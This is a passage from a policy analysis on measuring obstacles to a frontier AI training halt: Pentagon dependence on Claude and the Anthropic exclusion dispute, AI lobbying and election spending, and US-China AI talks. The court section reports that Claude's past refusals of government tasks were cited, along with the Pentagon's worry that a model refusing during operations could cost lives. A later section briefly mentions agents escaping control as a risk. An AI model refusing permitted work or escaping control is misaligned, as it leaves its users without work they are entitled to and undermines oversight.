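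A tracker could record the AI arsenal as a separate series, with the request, appropriation and obligations side by side. As of September 2026, only the request existed.

### Contract terms that make a supplier hard to replace

Spending is as poor a guide to dependence in the armed forces as it is elsewhere. Five features of a contract are better evidence of lock-in:

| Feature | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
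|---|---|---|
| Network | Unclassified office computers | Classified networks |
| Integration | A separate chatbot | Part of planning or targeting software |
| Length | A short trial | Several years, with options to extend |
| Exit terms | The supplier must help with the handover | No agreed transition |
| Second supplier | Another model already does the same job | Other models would need approval and testing |

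Classified networks are hard to enter because a supplier needs security approval, cleared staff and computing equipment cut off from the internet. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an official conceded the military would find it difficult to replace Claude quickly because rival companies "are just behind" in specialized government applications. The admission is fairly credible because it was awkward for the Pentagon, which was threatening to drop Claude at the time.

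A second contract does not guarantee a second supplier that can do the job. The consulting firm Forrester saw the four agreements of 2025 as a way to avoid vendor lock-in from the start, but the official's comment came seven months after the Pentagon had signed with all four companies. The relevant indicator is the number of models the military has tested on the same task and network.

Contract length can also understate lock-in, because a prototype that ends on schedule could lead to a much longer commitment. US law lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract without holding another competition, provided that it held one for the prototype. The four 2025 agreements were prototypes that lasted about two years at most, and HigherGov lists all of them as competed.

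### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best test so far of whether a military can give up a frontier model it uses in operations. Earlier that year, US forces had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon objected to a private company controlling how the military operated. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

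After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Within hours, OpenAI signed an agreement to handle classified information, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. On March 3, Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work involving Anthropic later became September 30, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). That was about seven months after Trump's order.

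Anthropic sued over both laws, in different courts, and got opposite results.

- **California:** on August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Hegseth's designation under the first law was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported. That law covers the risk that an adversary could compromise a military system. Her order permanently blocked the designation and the instruction to other agencies, but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
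- **Washington, D.C.:** on September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the government did not need to show bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it did.

The appeals court's reasons are relevant to military dependence. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivering it to the military. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had later fixed. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the court found this concern reasonable,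 according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The exclusion under the second law still stood in late November 2026, because the two laws are independent and the California order did not lift it. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from defense work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

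### One supplier or the whole technology

The dispute suggests that the Pentagon can replace a single supplier, but not immediately. On May 1, nine weeks after Trump's order, it signed agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had bought xAI's Grok models. Reflection AI, a startup, also signed, though it had not yet announced a commercial product, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its agreement therefore could not have replaced any of Claude's work at the time.

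No public record shows which tasks moved from Claude to other models, how long each move took or whether results got worse. The seven-month phase-out is a rough upper estimate of how long officials thought they needed, but they may have chosen it for political or legal reasons. Some use may have continued despite the ban. SiliconANGLE noted reports that the Pentagon was using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. If those reports are right, officials made an exception for the model that was hardest to replace.

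All of this concerns switching from one frontier model to another, which would be impossible in a full shutdown. The Pentagon's behavior suggests that it would not willingly accept a shutdown. It never proposed going back to planning operations without frontier models, and it responded to losing one supplier by signing up seven.

That doesn't prove the military couldn't go back to working without Claude. Anthropic's first federal deployments began around the middle of 2024, so even the earliest users had worked with Claude for less than two years when the dispute broke out. Officers who planned campaigns before then presumably still know how. The Pentagon also made its claim about lives at risk in a lawsuit, where it wanted to show that an unreliable model was dangerous. If people could die because a model refused an order, they could also die because the model became unavailable. The size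 of that risk depends on whether units keep a fallback, which the case did not settle.

The number of exemptions the Pentagon grants from its own ban, and the time each user requests, would be useful further evidence. A two-week outage drill to record how many planning staffs meet their deadlines, like the drills suggested for hospitals and banks, would also help.

The armed forces would object to a training halt mainly out of fear that China would keep improving the models its own forces use.

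### Small contracts and powerful customers

A reasonable objection is that defense contracts are too small to matter. The four developers' $8 million was less than a thousandth of 1% of the 2026 defense budget, and even the full $800 million would be less than 0.1%. The contracts also matter little to the developers. Anthropic's $200 million ceiling was little more than one day of its third-quarter sales, and the company grew quickly in 2026 while the Pentagon was trying to cut it off. Judged by contract totals, the military would be one of the least important sources of resistance to a halt in the economy.

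The military's influence has little to do with how much it spends. In the earlier inequality, defense use adds very little to C, the immediate cost of a halt, but could add a lot to R, the weight for organized losers. Generals have direct access to the president and can cite classified evidence that legislators outside a few committees can't check. Politicians are also reluctant to overrule them on questions of national survival.

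The armed forces may not need to block a halt if they can win an exemption. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In 1997 the United States refused to join the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines after other governments rejected its request for an exception in Korea. Letting the military keep running existing models would do little damage to a training halt, but letting it train new ones would largely defeat the halt, because developers could continue under defense contracts. An exemption for training would also make an international agreement almost impossible to verify, since rival states would want to inspect the sites that the exemption kept closed.

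The scope of military exemptions in existing AI laws and in drafts of any halt agreement would be a useful indicator. It would be qualitative at first, but a tracker could record whether each text exempts the military's use of AI models, its training of them, or both. These texts would show what governments had conceded to the military more directly than any contract total.

The Anthropic dispute is partial evidence of the military's power. A developer tried to limit what the armed forces could do with its model, and the administration punished it so severely that a judge found illegal retaliation. But Hegseth and Trump wanted the same thing, so the dispute doesn't show what would happen if a president wanted a halt and the Pentagon opposed it. The president commands the armed forces, and the appeals court was willing to defer to the executive on national security. The government also cited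 national security in its June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A president who saw frontier AI as the greater danger could use similar powers against its developers, so the military's best chance to prevent a halt would be before the president decided.

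## Measuring the industry's lobbying and election spending

Generals can object to a halt in private, but companies rely more on lobbying and election spending, much of which US law requires them to disclose. These disclosures are the most direct evidence for R, the weight for organized losers in the earlier inequality, but they are easy to misread. AI companies spent record sums on lobbying in 2026, yet most of the Republicans whom AI money supported in close races lost in the November midterms.

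### What companies have to disclose

Federal lobbying reports are the most regular source of spending data. Companies and lobbying firms file them with Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying spending, including payments to outside firms, and each outside firm reports what its clients paid. The reports list bills and issues but don't divide the money among them. If a company spends $3 million lobbying on taxes, copyright and AI, outsiders can't tell whether AI accounted for $2.9 million or $50,000.

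The reports also miss a lot of influence. The law counts people as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time they spend on a client, so a chief executive can have dinner with the president without registering. Some regulatory work doesn't count either. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives the example of Rich Glick, a former chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. His consulting firm now represents data-center companies in the talks that shape the rules of PJM, the grid operator.

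Election spending appears in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but political nonprofits usually don't have to.

Federal reports leave out lobbying of state governments, which is a serious gap because states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI. Each state has its own reporting rules and timetable. California collects reports every quarter and New York every two months, for example, so a national total would require reconciling fifty systems.

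### Building a low and a high total

A tracker could calculate two federal totals each quarter:

1. Download the quarter's reports and replace any that the filer later amended.
2. For the low count, add up the reports of companies whose main business is frontier models, which in 2026 means OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta train frontier models too, but their reports cover everything else they lobby on.
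3. For the high count, search the issue descriptions for a fixed list of AI terms and add the whole total of every client that matches.
4. Count each client once, using its own report if it filed one and its outside firms' reports if it didn't.
5. Publish both totals with the list of companies and search terms.

The low count was $2.58 million in the first quarter of 2026, $3.17 million in the second and $3.64 million in the third. These figures combine half-year totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), second-quarter totals from Quartz (2026) and third-quarter totals from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic accounted for $5.64 million of the nine-month total, about 45 minutes of its third-quarter sales. Ten times that amount would still be less than a day of sales, so current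 spending is a poor guide to what the industry could spend if a halt seemed likely.

Published totals for third-quarter lobbying spending conflict. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog group POGO, gives about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million, including $2.15 million from Nvidia. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it can't explain why the same three numbers have two different totals. POGO may have added outside firms' reports to company totals that already included them. OpenAI and Anthropic alone paid outside firms $820,000 in the first quarter, so the $1.7 million gap is about the size that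 double counting would produce, and the lower total is safer to use.

| Count | What it adds up | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports | January–September 2026 | $9.4 million |
| Middle | 11 large technology companies and their trade groups, all issues | January–June 2026 | $41.8 million |
| High, outside firms only | Lobbying firms' income from clients naming AI | January–March 2026 | Over $53 million |
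| High, two groups of industries | Clients naming AI in health, finance, insurance and real estate, all issues | 2025 | $503 million |

The $41.8 million figure comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). A subheading there gives the period as April to June, but $41.8 million averages about $230,000 a day only over six months.

*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) describes a Bloomberg Government analysis that put AI lobbying spending at $53 million, the latest high count. The figure leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists, so it captures less than a third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending. It is also too broad, since the search terms for an earlier version, listed in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), include "robotics"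 and "smart glasses".

The high counts don't form a consistent series either. Oprysko reports that the first-quarter figure was 36% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government put total 2025 spending at almost $130 million, which would leave an average of only about $30 million for each later quarter. AI lobbying probably didn't shrink during 2025, so the analysts may have changed their method between the two reports. The 36% increase is therefore more reliable than any growth rate calculated by comparing the $53 million with the 2025 total.

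A complete high count would be much larger and even harder to interpret. The $503 million in the table comes from an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, and much of it paid for lobbying on matters such as Medicare payments and banking rules. If a hospital group that spends $20 million a year mentions AI for the first time, the high count rises by $20 million, although the group's spending may have barely increased.

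Counting clients avoids that problem. OpenSecrets found 774 organizations lobbying on AI in 2025, while Tanglis and O'Grady found more than 1,000, partly because they also searched for data centers and autonomous vehicles. Tanglis and O'Grady identified 3,570 AI lobbyists, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Many of these clients would have little reason to fight a training halt. Some of the newcomers hired lobbyists to sell AI tools to the government, and others only wanted advance notice of new rules.

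### Super PACs and large donors

Two super PAC networks dominated AI election spending in the 2026 cycle. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

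The $79 million includes money for and against regulation, so a rise in the total doesn't show that a halt has become harder. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one Democratic contest in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores there, and Public First supported him. Bores co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety.

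Stan reports figures for the Bores race that add up to about $23 million, nearly $2 million more than Sledge's total. Sledge worked directly from FEC records, so his figure is probably better. Trackers can settle such differences by adding up the ad purchases in the filings. They should count each purchase only once, because super PACs often report it in a quick notice and again in a regular report.

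International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) mistakenly describes Anthropic's gift of at least $20 million as money for a super PAC. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the money to a nonprofit associated with Public First and barred it from spending the money on elections, so the gift doesn't belong in an election total. It may still have helped indirectly by freeing other donors' money for campaigns.

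Wealthy individuals gave far more than the super PACs spent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Elon Musk's spending in support of Republicans at about $224 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million. These sums total $390 million, but the donors had interests besides AI, such as Musk's rocket business. Some of the money also appears in the super PAC total, since Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. A tracker should list large donors separately and not add their gifts to super PAC spending.

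### How the industry's candidates fared

The industry's largest spending in a competitive general election race went to a candidate who lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites a Fortune count in which most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races lost.

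Bores lost too, although Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Leading the Future defeated a leading advocate of regulation, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Win rates don't measure influence well, because super PACs choose whom to support. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. If a super PAC supports 40 candidates who each already have a 95% chance of winning, about 38 will win even if its money has no effect. The Graham money had the opposite problem, since much of it arrived when she was already in trouble. Money spent on safe seats more likely buys access to people who will stay in Congress for years. Spending against a candidate like Bores may also frighten other legislators, which election results wouldn't show.

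Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) compares election results with Newsweek's earlier scores of every member of Congress, which ranged from AI skeptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 were boosters. That would be striking if half of all House Republicans were boosters but unremarkable if 85% were, and Newsweek doesn't give the share. The Senate figure of 60% is wrong as printed. Two of the five defeated Republican senators scored as boosters, which is 40%, and Newsweek reaches 60% only by counting Graham because of the money spent on her.

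### What voters said about data centers

Public hostility was much clearer than the effect of the industry's money. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times. This result doesn't show which way those voters leaned, because someone who wanted data-center jobs could also have called the issue major. It also doesn't separate AI from data centers, or show how many voters cared more about prices or Trump.

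The local votes are better evidence because they show which side voters took. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, while International Business Times, citing Semafor, reports that more than 30 restrictions passed. Both can be true, since 40 is more than 30, and early counts may have missed late results or used a narrower definition. A tracker could settle this by listing every measure with its place, text and result. The votes came only from places where opponents had put the question on the ballot, so the 98% rejection rate isn't an estimate of national opinion. Gallup's finding from earlier in 2026 that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center in their area is more representative.

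The day after the election, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centers, according to Politico, as cited in The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has called for a moratorium on new data centers in her state. Investors also worried about such limits, and AI shares fell sharply that week.

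But a moratorium on new data centers wouldn't halt frontier AI, because developers could keep training larger models on the chips they already have, or build abroad. Many voters were also angry about electricity bills, water and tax breaks. If developers paid the full cost of their power, as Hinojosa wants, much of the opposition could disappear while frontier training continued.

The vote is still relevant to a halt because a moratorium and a training halt would hurt many of the same companies. It showed that politicians can gain by imposing losses on a rich, organized industry, so a high R doesn't guarantee that the industry wins. Democrats won control of Congress, but Trump can veto its bills, and observers expected investigations before any major federal law.

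### Power or alarm

Lobbying spending often rises because a company is in trouble. In early 2026 Anthropic spent more on lobbying than in any earlier quarter, and it reported talking to lawmakers about defense procurement and "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Those were the issues in its dispute with the Pentagon. The record third quarter followed months of public criticism and came as Congress was considering new rules. Since the midterms OpenAI has reportedly planned a new public relations campaign, and Meta is building a team to improve its relations with Democrats. If the reports due in January 2027 show another record, the most likely reason will be the industry's defeat in the midterms.

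Lobbying can also support restrictions. OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying topics included safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, which could make it easier for rivals to coordinate on safety. A tracker could record whether each bill would tighten or loosen control of frontier development and which side each company took.

The crypto industry shows that political spending and results can be only weakly connected. By October it had spent more than $200 million on the 2026 elections, but in September the Senate blocked the Clarity Act, a bill the industry badly wanted, in a 49–50 vote, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington* (2026). The industry did much better with the executive branch, which closed the Justice Department's crypto enforcement team, a success that counting only votes in Congress would have missed.

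### Measuring results instead

Better indicators would record what the industry obtained. Counting failed bills isn't enough, because recent Congresses have passed only about 2% of their bills. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and at that rate around 97 would fail even if nobody lobbied against them. A tracker should follow only bills that clear a committee or a chamber, and compare the text at each stage.

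New York's RAISE Act shows how to track the weakening of a bill. The legislature passed it in 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor agreed to sign it with penalties of $1 million and $3 million, a cut of 90%. Companies had lobbied against the bill, though nobody can prove how much of the cut they caused. For a halt, the most important provisions to track are those that would let officials stop a training run or block a release.

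The industry had mixed results at the federal level in 2025. It lost when Senate Republicans forced the removal of a ban on state AI laws from a tax bill. Bloomberg Government reports that later that year, lawmakers dropped limits on chip sales to China from a defense bill, and Nvidia won permission to sell there. Each permission or exemption of this kind could be added to the list of military exemptions suggested earlier, with its date, its beneficiary and the rule it weakened.

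Movement between government and industry is easier to count. New federal lobbyists must list any senior government posts they held in the previous 20 years, so a tracker could calculate what share of AI lobbyists held such posts. One lobbyist at DLA Piper, a firm that represents OpenAI, was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. Two former members of Congress lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for data-center builders and their investors. For people who move from industry into government, financial disclosures show which companies they came from.

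A raw count of former officials would have the same flaw as a raw total of spending, because some of them work in favor of restrictions. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, run Public First. A tracker would need to record each person's employer and what that employer wants. The most useful group to track for a halt would be former officials who had worked on chip exports, model testing or defense.

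## Measuring China's dependence for a halt by both countries

Even if a US president overcame all domestic lobbying against a halt, the United States would still need China to take part, because a halt by the United States alone would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Barnett thinks governments could plausibly build a halt around an agreement between the two countries, with each bringing in its allies. Nearly all the indicators so far cover only one of the two countries.

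### The less willing country decides

Each country's ratio is D × S divided by C × R, the left and right sides of the earlier inequality, and a halt is feasible there if the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1.4 in the United States and 0.8 in China, the average is 1.1, but China would refuse, so there would be no joint halt. The smaller of the two ratios is therefore the useful one for the pair.

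A tracker that covers only the United States can therefore wrongly show the window for a joint halt opening or closing. If a market crash raised the US ratio from 0.7 to 1.4, the tracker would show that the window had opened, although China's ratio was still 0.8. If the US ratio then slipped to 1.1, it would show the window closing, although nothing had changed for a joint halt.

The two ratios also affect each other, because each country fears that the other will pull ahead. The ratio to estimate is therefore the one each government would have if it knew that the other would comply. A Chinese official's statement that China won't stop alone gives very little evidence about China's ratio in that case.

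The United States may be no more willing than China to halt frontier AI. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) Chinese companies can't fund election campaigns as American ones do, but China has its own sources of resistance that lobbying disclosures can't reveal, such as provincial officials and managers of state firms whose careers depend on AI projects.

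### Unequal losses and the price of a deal

Even a halt that is worth having for the two countries together can fail if one of them bears too much of the cost. In this invented example, S and R are 1 in both countries:

| | Largest loss leaders would accept | Cost of the halt | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $600 billion | $400 billion | +$200 billion |
| China | $200 billion | $300 billion | −$100 billion |
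| Together | $800 billion | $700 billion | +$100 billion |

China refuses the halt, although its total cost is less than the two countries together would be willing to bear. A US concession worth between $100 billion and $200 billion to China would make both countries willing to halt, if it cost the United States about as much as China gained. The concession could be lower tariffs, or licenses for chips that would only run existing models in monitored data centers.

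This gives both governments a reason to misstate their dependence. If China claimed that a halt would cost it $350 billion, it could ask for at least $150 billion, and the United States might still pay. If it claimed $450 billion, it would have to ask for at least $250 billion, and the talks would fail even though a deal was possible. A government that inflated its statistics on AI use could therefore win concessions or prevent an agreement.

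US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade talks and the AI talks, so such a bargain would at least have negotiators. But a quarrel over tariffs could stall the AI talks. The countries' trade truce is due to expire in January 2027, and Washington was reportedly planning new tariffs in late November, according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs*.

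A training halt would also freeze the two countries' relative positions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in chips, though he was defending US export controls at the time. A government that is behind might welcome a halt because it stops the leader from getting further ahead, or reject it because it makes the disadvantage permanent. Investment and adoption figures cannot show which Beijing would do.

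### What the Chinese figures count

Four kinds of figure are the obvious candidates for a Chinese series, and each has a problem with its definition.

The first is China's official count of generative-AI users. It counts people, while the US Census Bureau's main AI survey counts firms, but both measure only the lowest level of the earlier scale from trial to lost ability. The reported rate also depends on whether it is a share of the population or of internet users. If a country has 1,000 people, of whom 800 are online and 500 use generative AI, the rate is 50% of the population or 62.5% of internet users.

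China's official figure for the size of its AI industry is even harder to interpret. Suppose a factory robot sells for 100,000 yuan and contains AI software worth 5,000 yuan. Counting the whole robot as AI adds 20 times as much to the total as counting only the software. Like US revenue totals, the figure can count some sales twice, for example if it includes both the robot and the chips its maker bought.

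Capital expenditure by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance is the Chinese measure that most closely matches a US indicator. Analysts can express it as a share of China's GDP, with both figures in yuan to avoid disputes over exchange rates. They should add up quarterly figures rather than annual ones, because Alibaba's financial year ends in March and Tencent's in December. ByteDance is privately held, so its figure usually comes from press reports and should be listed separately.

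Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centers abroad. Rent usually counts as an operating expense, so capex understates what they spend on AI. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access, along with access to advanced chips. If the restriction works, companies may build data centers in China to replace the computing power they rented, and their capex could rise sharply even if they don't use more AI.

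Like Pentagon contract ceilings, the announced sizes of state investment funds can exceed what is spent, so a tracker needs the amounts the funds have paid out. Funds also invest in one another, so adding up their announcements can count the same money twice. If a national fund announces 100 billion yuan, and 30 billion of that comes from a province that lists the same 30 billion as its own AI fund, the two announcements add up to 130 billion yuan when only 100 billion has been committed.

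### What the AI Plus targets measure

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through the economy. The plan's target penetration rate for intelligent devices and AI agents is more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Penetration is loosely defined, and a high rate would not show whether a hospital or a factory could manage without the models. If people replace their phones every three years and every new phone has AI features, two-thirds of phones will have them after two years, whether or not anyone uses them. A high rate could also combine near-universal AI phones with very few working agents.

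A target is also a plan for future use, so it isn't evidence of present use. It does show commitment, because Chinese leaders would have to abandon a published plan to reverse course. Provincial officials who know what Beijing wants have reason to report that they are on schedule, so the reported rate may rise fastest where officials are most ambitious. That is a good reason to record targets and results in separate columns.

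China's AI Plus plan is much less of an obstacle to a training halt than it looks. Its headline targets are for the adoption of devices and agents, many of which could run on existing models. China could in principle stop training more capable models and still try to reach 90% adoption by 2030, but a full shutdown of AI would make the plan unworkable.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, also covers AI. Chinese five-year plans distinguish binding targets, which officials must meet, from expected ones, which they mostly leave to the market. A tracker could record whether each AI target is binding or expected, whether it concerns using AI or developing new models, and whether later documents change it. Targets for developing new models would conflict directly with a training halt. If China quietly downgraded one of these targets, that would be better evidence of flexibility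 than a speech about safety.

### Local governments, state firms and the military

Since 2025, many local governments and state-owned firms have installed models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Announcements of these installations are weak evidence of dependence, for the same reason that a $1 chatbot contract with a US agency is.

DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an office can run a copy on its own servers without paying the company. DeepSeek's revenue therefore understates official use, although the announcements overstate it. A full shutdown would require Beijing to find and switch off each of those copies, including unreported ones.

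Military use is harder to see. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as saying that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. That is evidence of an aim, and researchers can look for purchases in the tenders that Chinese military units publish, which may name the task, the buyer and sometimes the winning supplier. A tender, like a US budget request, is an early stage of spending, so it doesn't prove that a supplier delivered a working system. Secret purchases don't appear in published tenders.

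Tenders also disappear from public websites, which can make a decline look like growth. If the military publishes 200 AI tenders in one year and 180 in the next, then removes 80 of the first year's, a search at the end of the second year finds 120 and 180. That looks like a 50% increase, when the number published actually fell by 10%. Researchers can avoid this error by saving each notice on the day it appears. But if the military publishes fewer notices, an archive can't show whether the cause is secrecy or lower demand.

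### Checking the official numbers

Chip import figures, electricity data and company accounts come from different sources, so a local official would find it hard to inflate all of them at once.

- **Chip imports:** these show how much new foreign computing power enters the country legally. Bessent reports a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that China may buy under license, and explains it by China's efforts to build its own chips. Smuggled and rented chips would also reduce legal orders, so low imports don't show that China needs little computing power. Analysts would have to add estimates of domestic chip production.
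- **Electricity use:** this can reveal idle data centers. If a city claims 100,000 AI chips and each needs one kilowatt with cooling, running them all year would take 876 gigawatt-hours. If the site used 100, its chips were busy for about 11% of the time at most. National figures are less useful because ordinary data centers use electricity too.
- **Company accounts:** the accounts of listed firms are harder to inflate than a provincial report, because auditors check them. If officials report that the number of AI users has doubled while cloud revenue stays flat, either prices fell or the new users are doing very little.

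These checks can show that a claimed deployment is mostly idle, but they don't measure how easily it could be replaced. A busy data center might be running tasks that people could easily do another way.

The next table lists US figures from earlier sections beside the names of the nearest Chinese series, without their values. Anyone who adds the values should take each from the latest official release or company filing and record its definition. A blank means there is no counterpart or no like-for-like comparison.

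| Subject | US figure | Nearest Chinese series | Like-for-like comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of large technology companies | 1.4% of GDP in 2025 | Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance capex over China's GDP | Roughly, with ByteDance estimated |
| Business adoption | 24.6% of firms in autumn 2026 | Count of generative-AI users | |
| AI revenue | About 0.3% of GDP for two developers | Official size of the AI industry | |
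| Government use | About 2,100 federal uses in 2024 | Announced DeepSeek installations | |
| Military purchases | About $8 million obligated to four developers in 2025 | Published tenders | |
| National adoption target | | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | |

Only the capex row allows a ratio between the two countries, and even that compares five American companies with three Chinese ones. Asking firms in both countries the same survey question would improve the comparison far more than another estimate of the industry's size. The question suggested earlier for the Census Bureau, about how long a firm would need to do its most important AI-assisted task without AI, would translate easily.

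### Where the US–China dialogue stands

Bessent and He held the first round of AI talks in the United States in September 2026, alongside trade negotiations. now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that they agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups.

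After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, each government published its own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews quotes both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the texts otherwise nearly match. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another meeting by or in November, and neither mentions a limit on development.

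The incident channel exists on paper, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved on the Chinese side and expected the November round to take up such questions. It listed common definitions of serious risk, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a place for AI in wider talks that include more countries.

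The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent's agenda included exchanging good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would not reduce military dependence on AI, since a commander can approve every strike and still be unable to plan one without the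 software.

The next round was set for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place or what it had produced. A tracker could record the dialogue's progress on a simple scale:

1. The two governments meet to discuss AI risks.
2. They warn each other of serious incidents under written rules.
3. They exchange information about large data centers and the abilities of unreleased models, which Barnett recommends as groundwork for verification.
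4. They let each other's inspectors check those sites.
5. They limit training.

On this scale, the countries reached step 1 in September and have agreed in principle to step 2. The number of meetings would be a poor measure of progress, because two governments can meet every month without moving past step 1.

### Whether Beijing would consider limits

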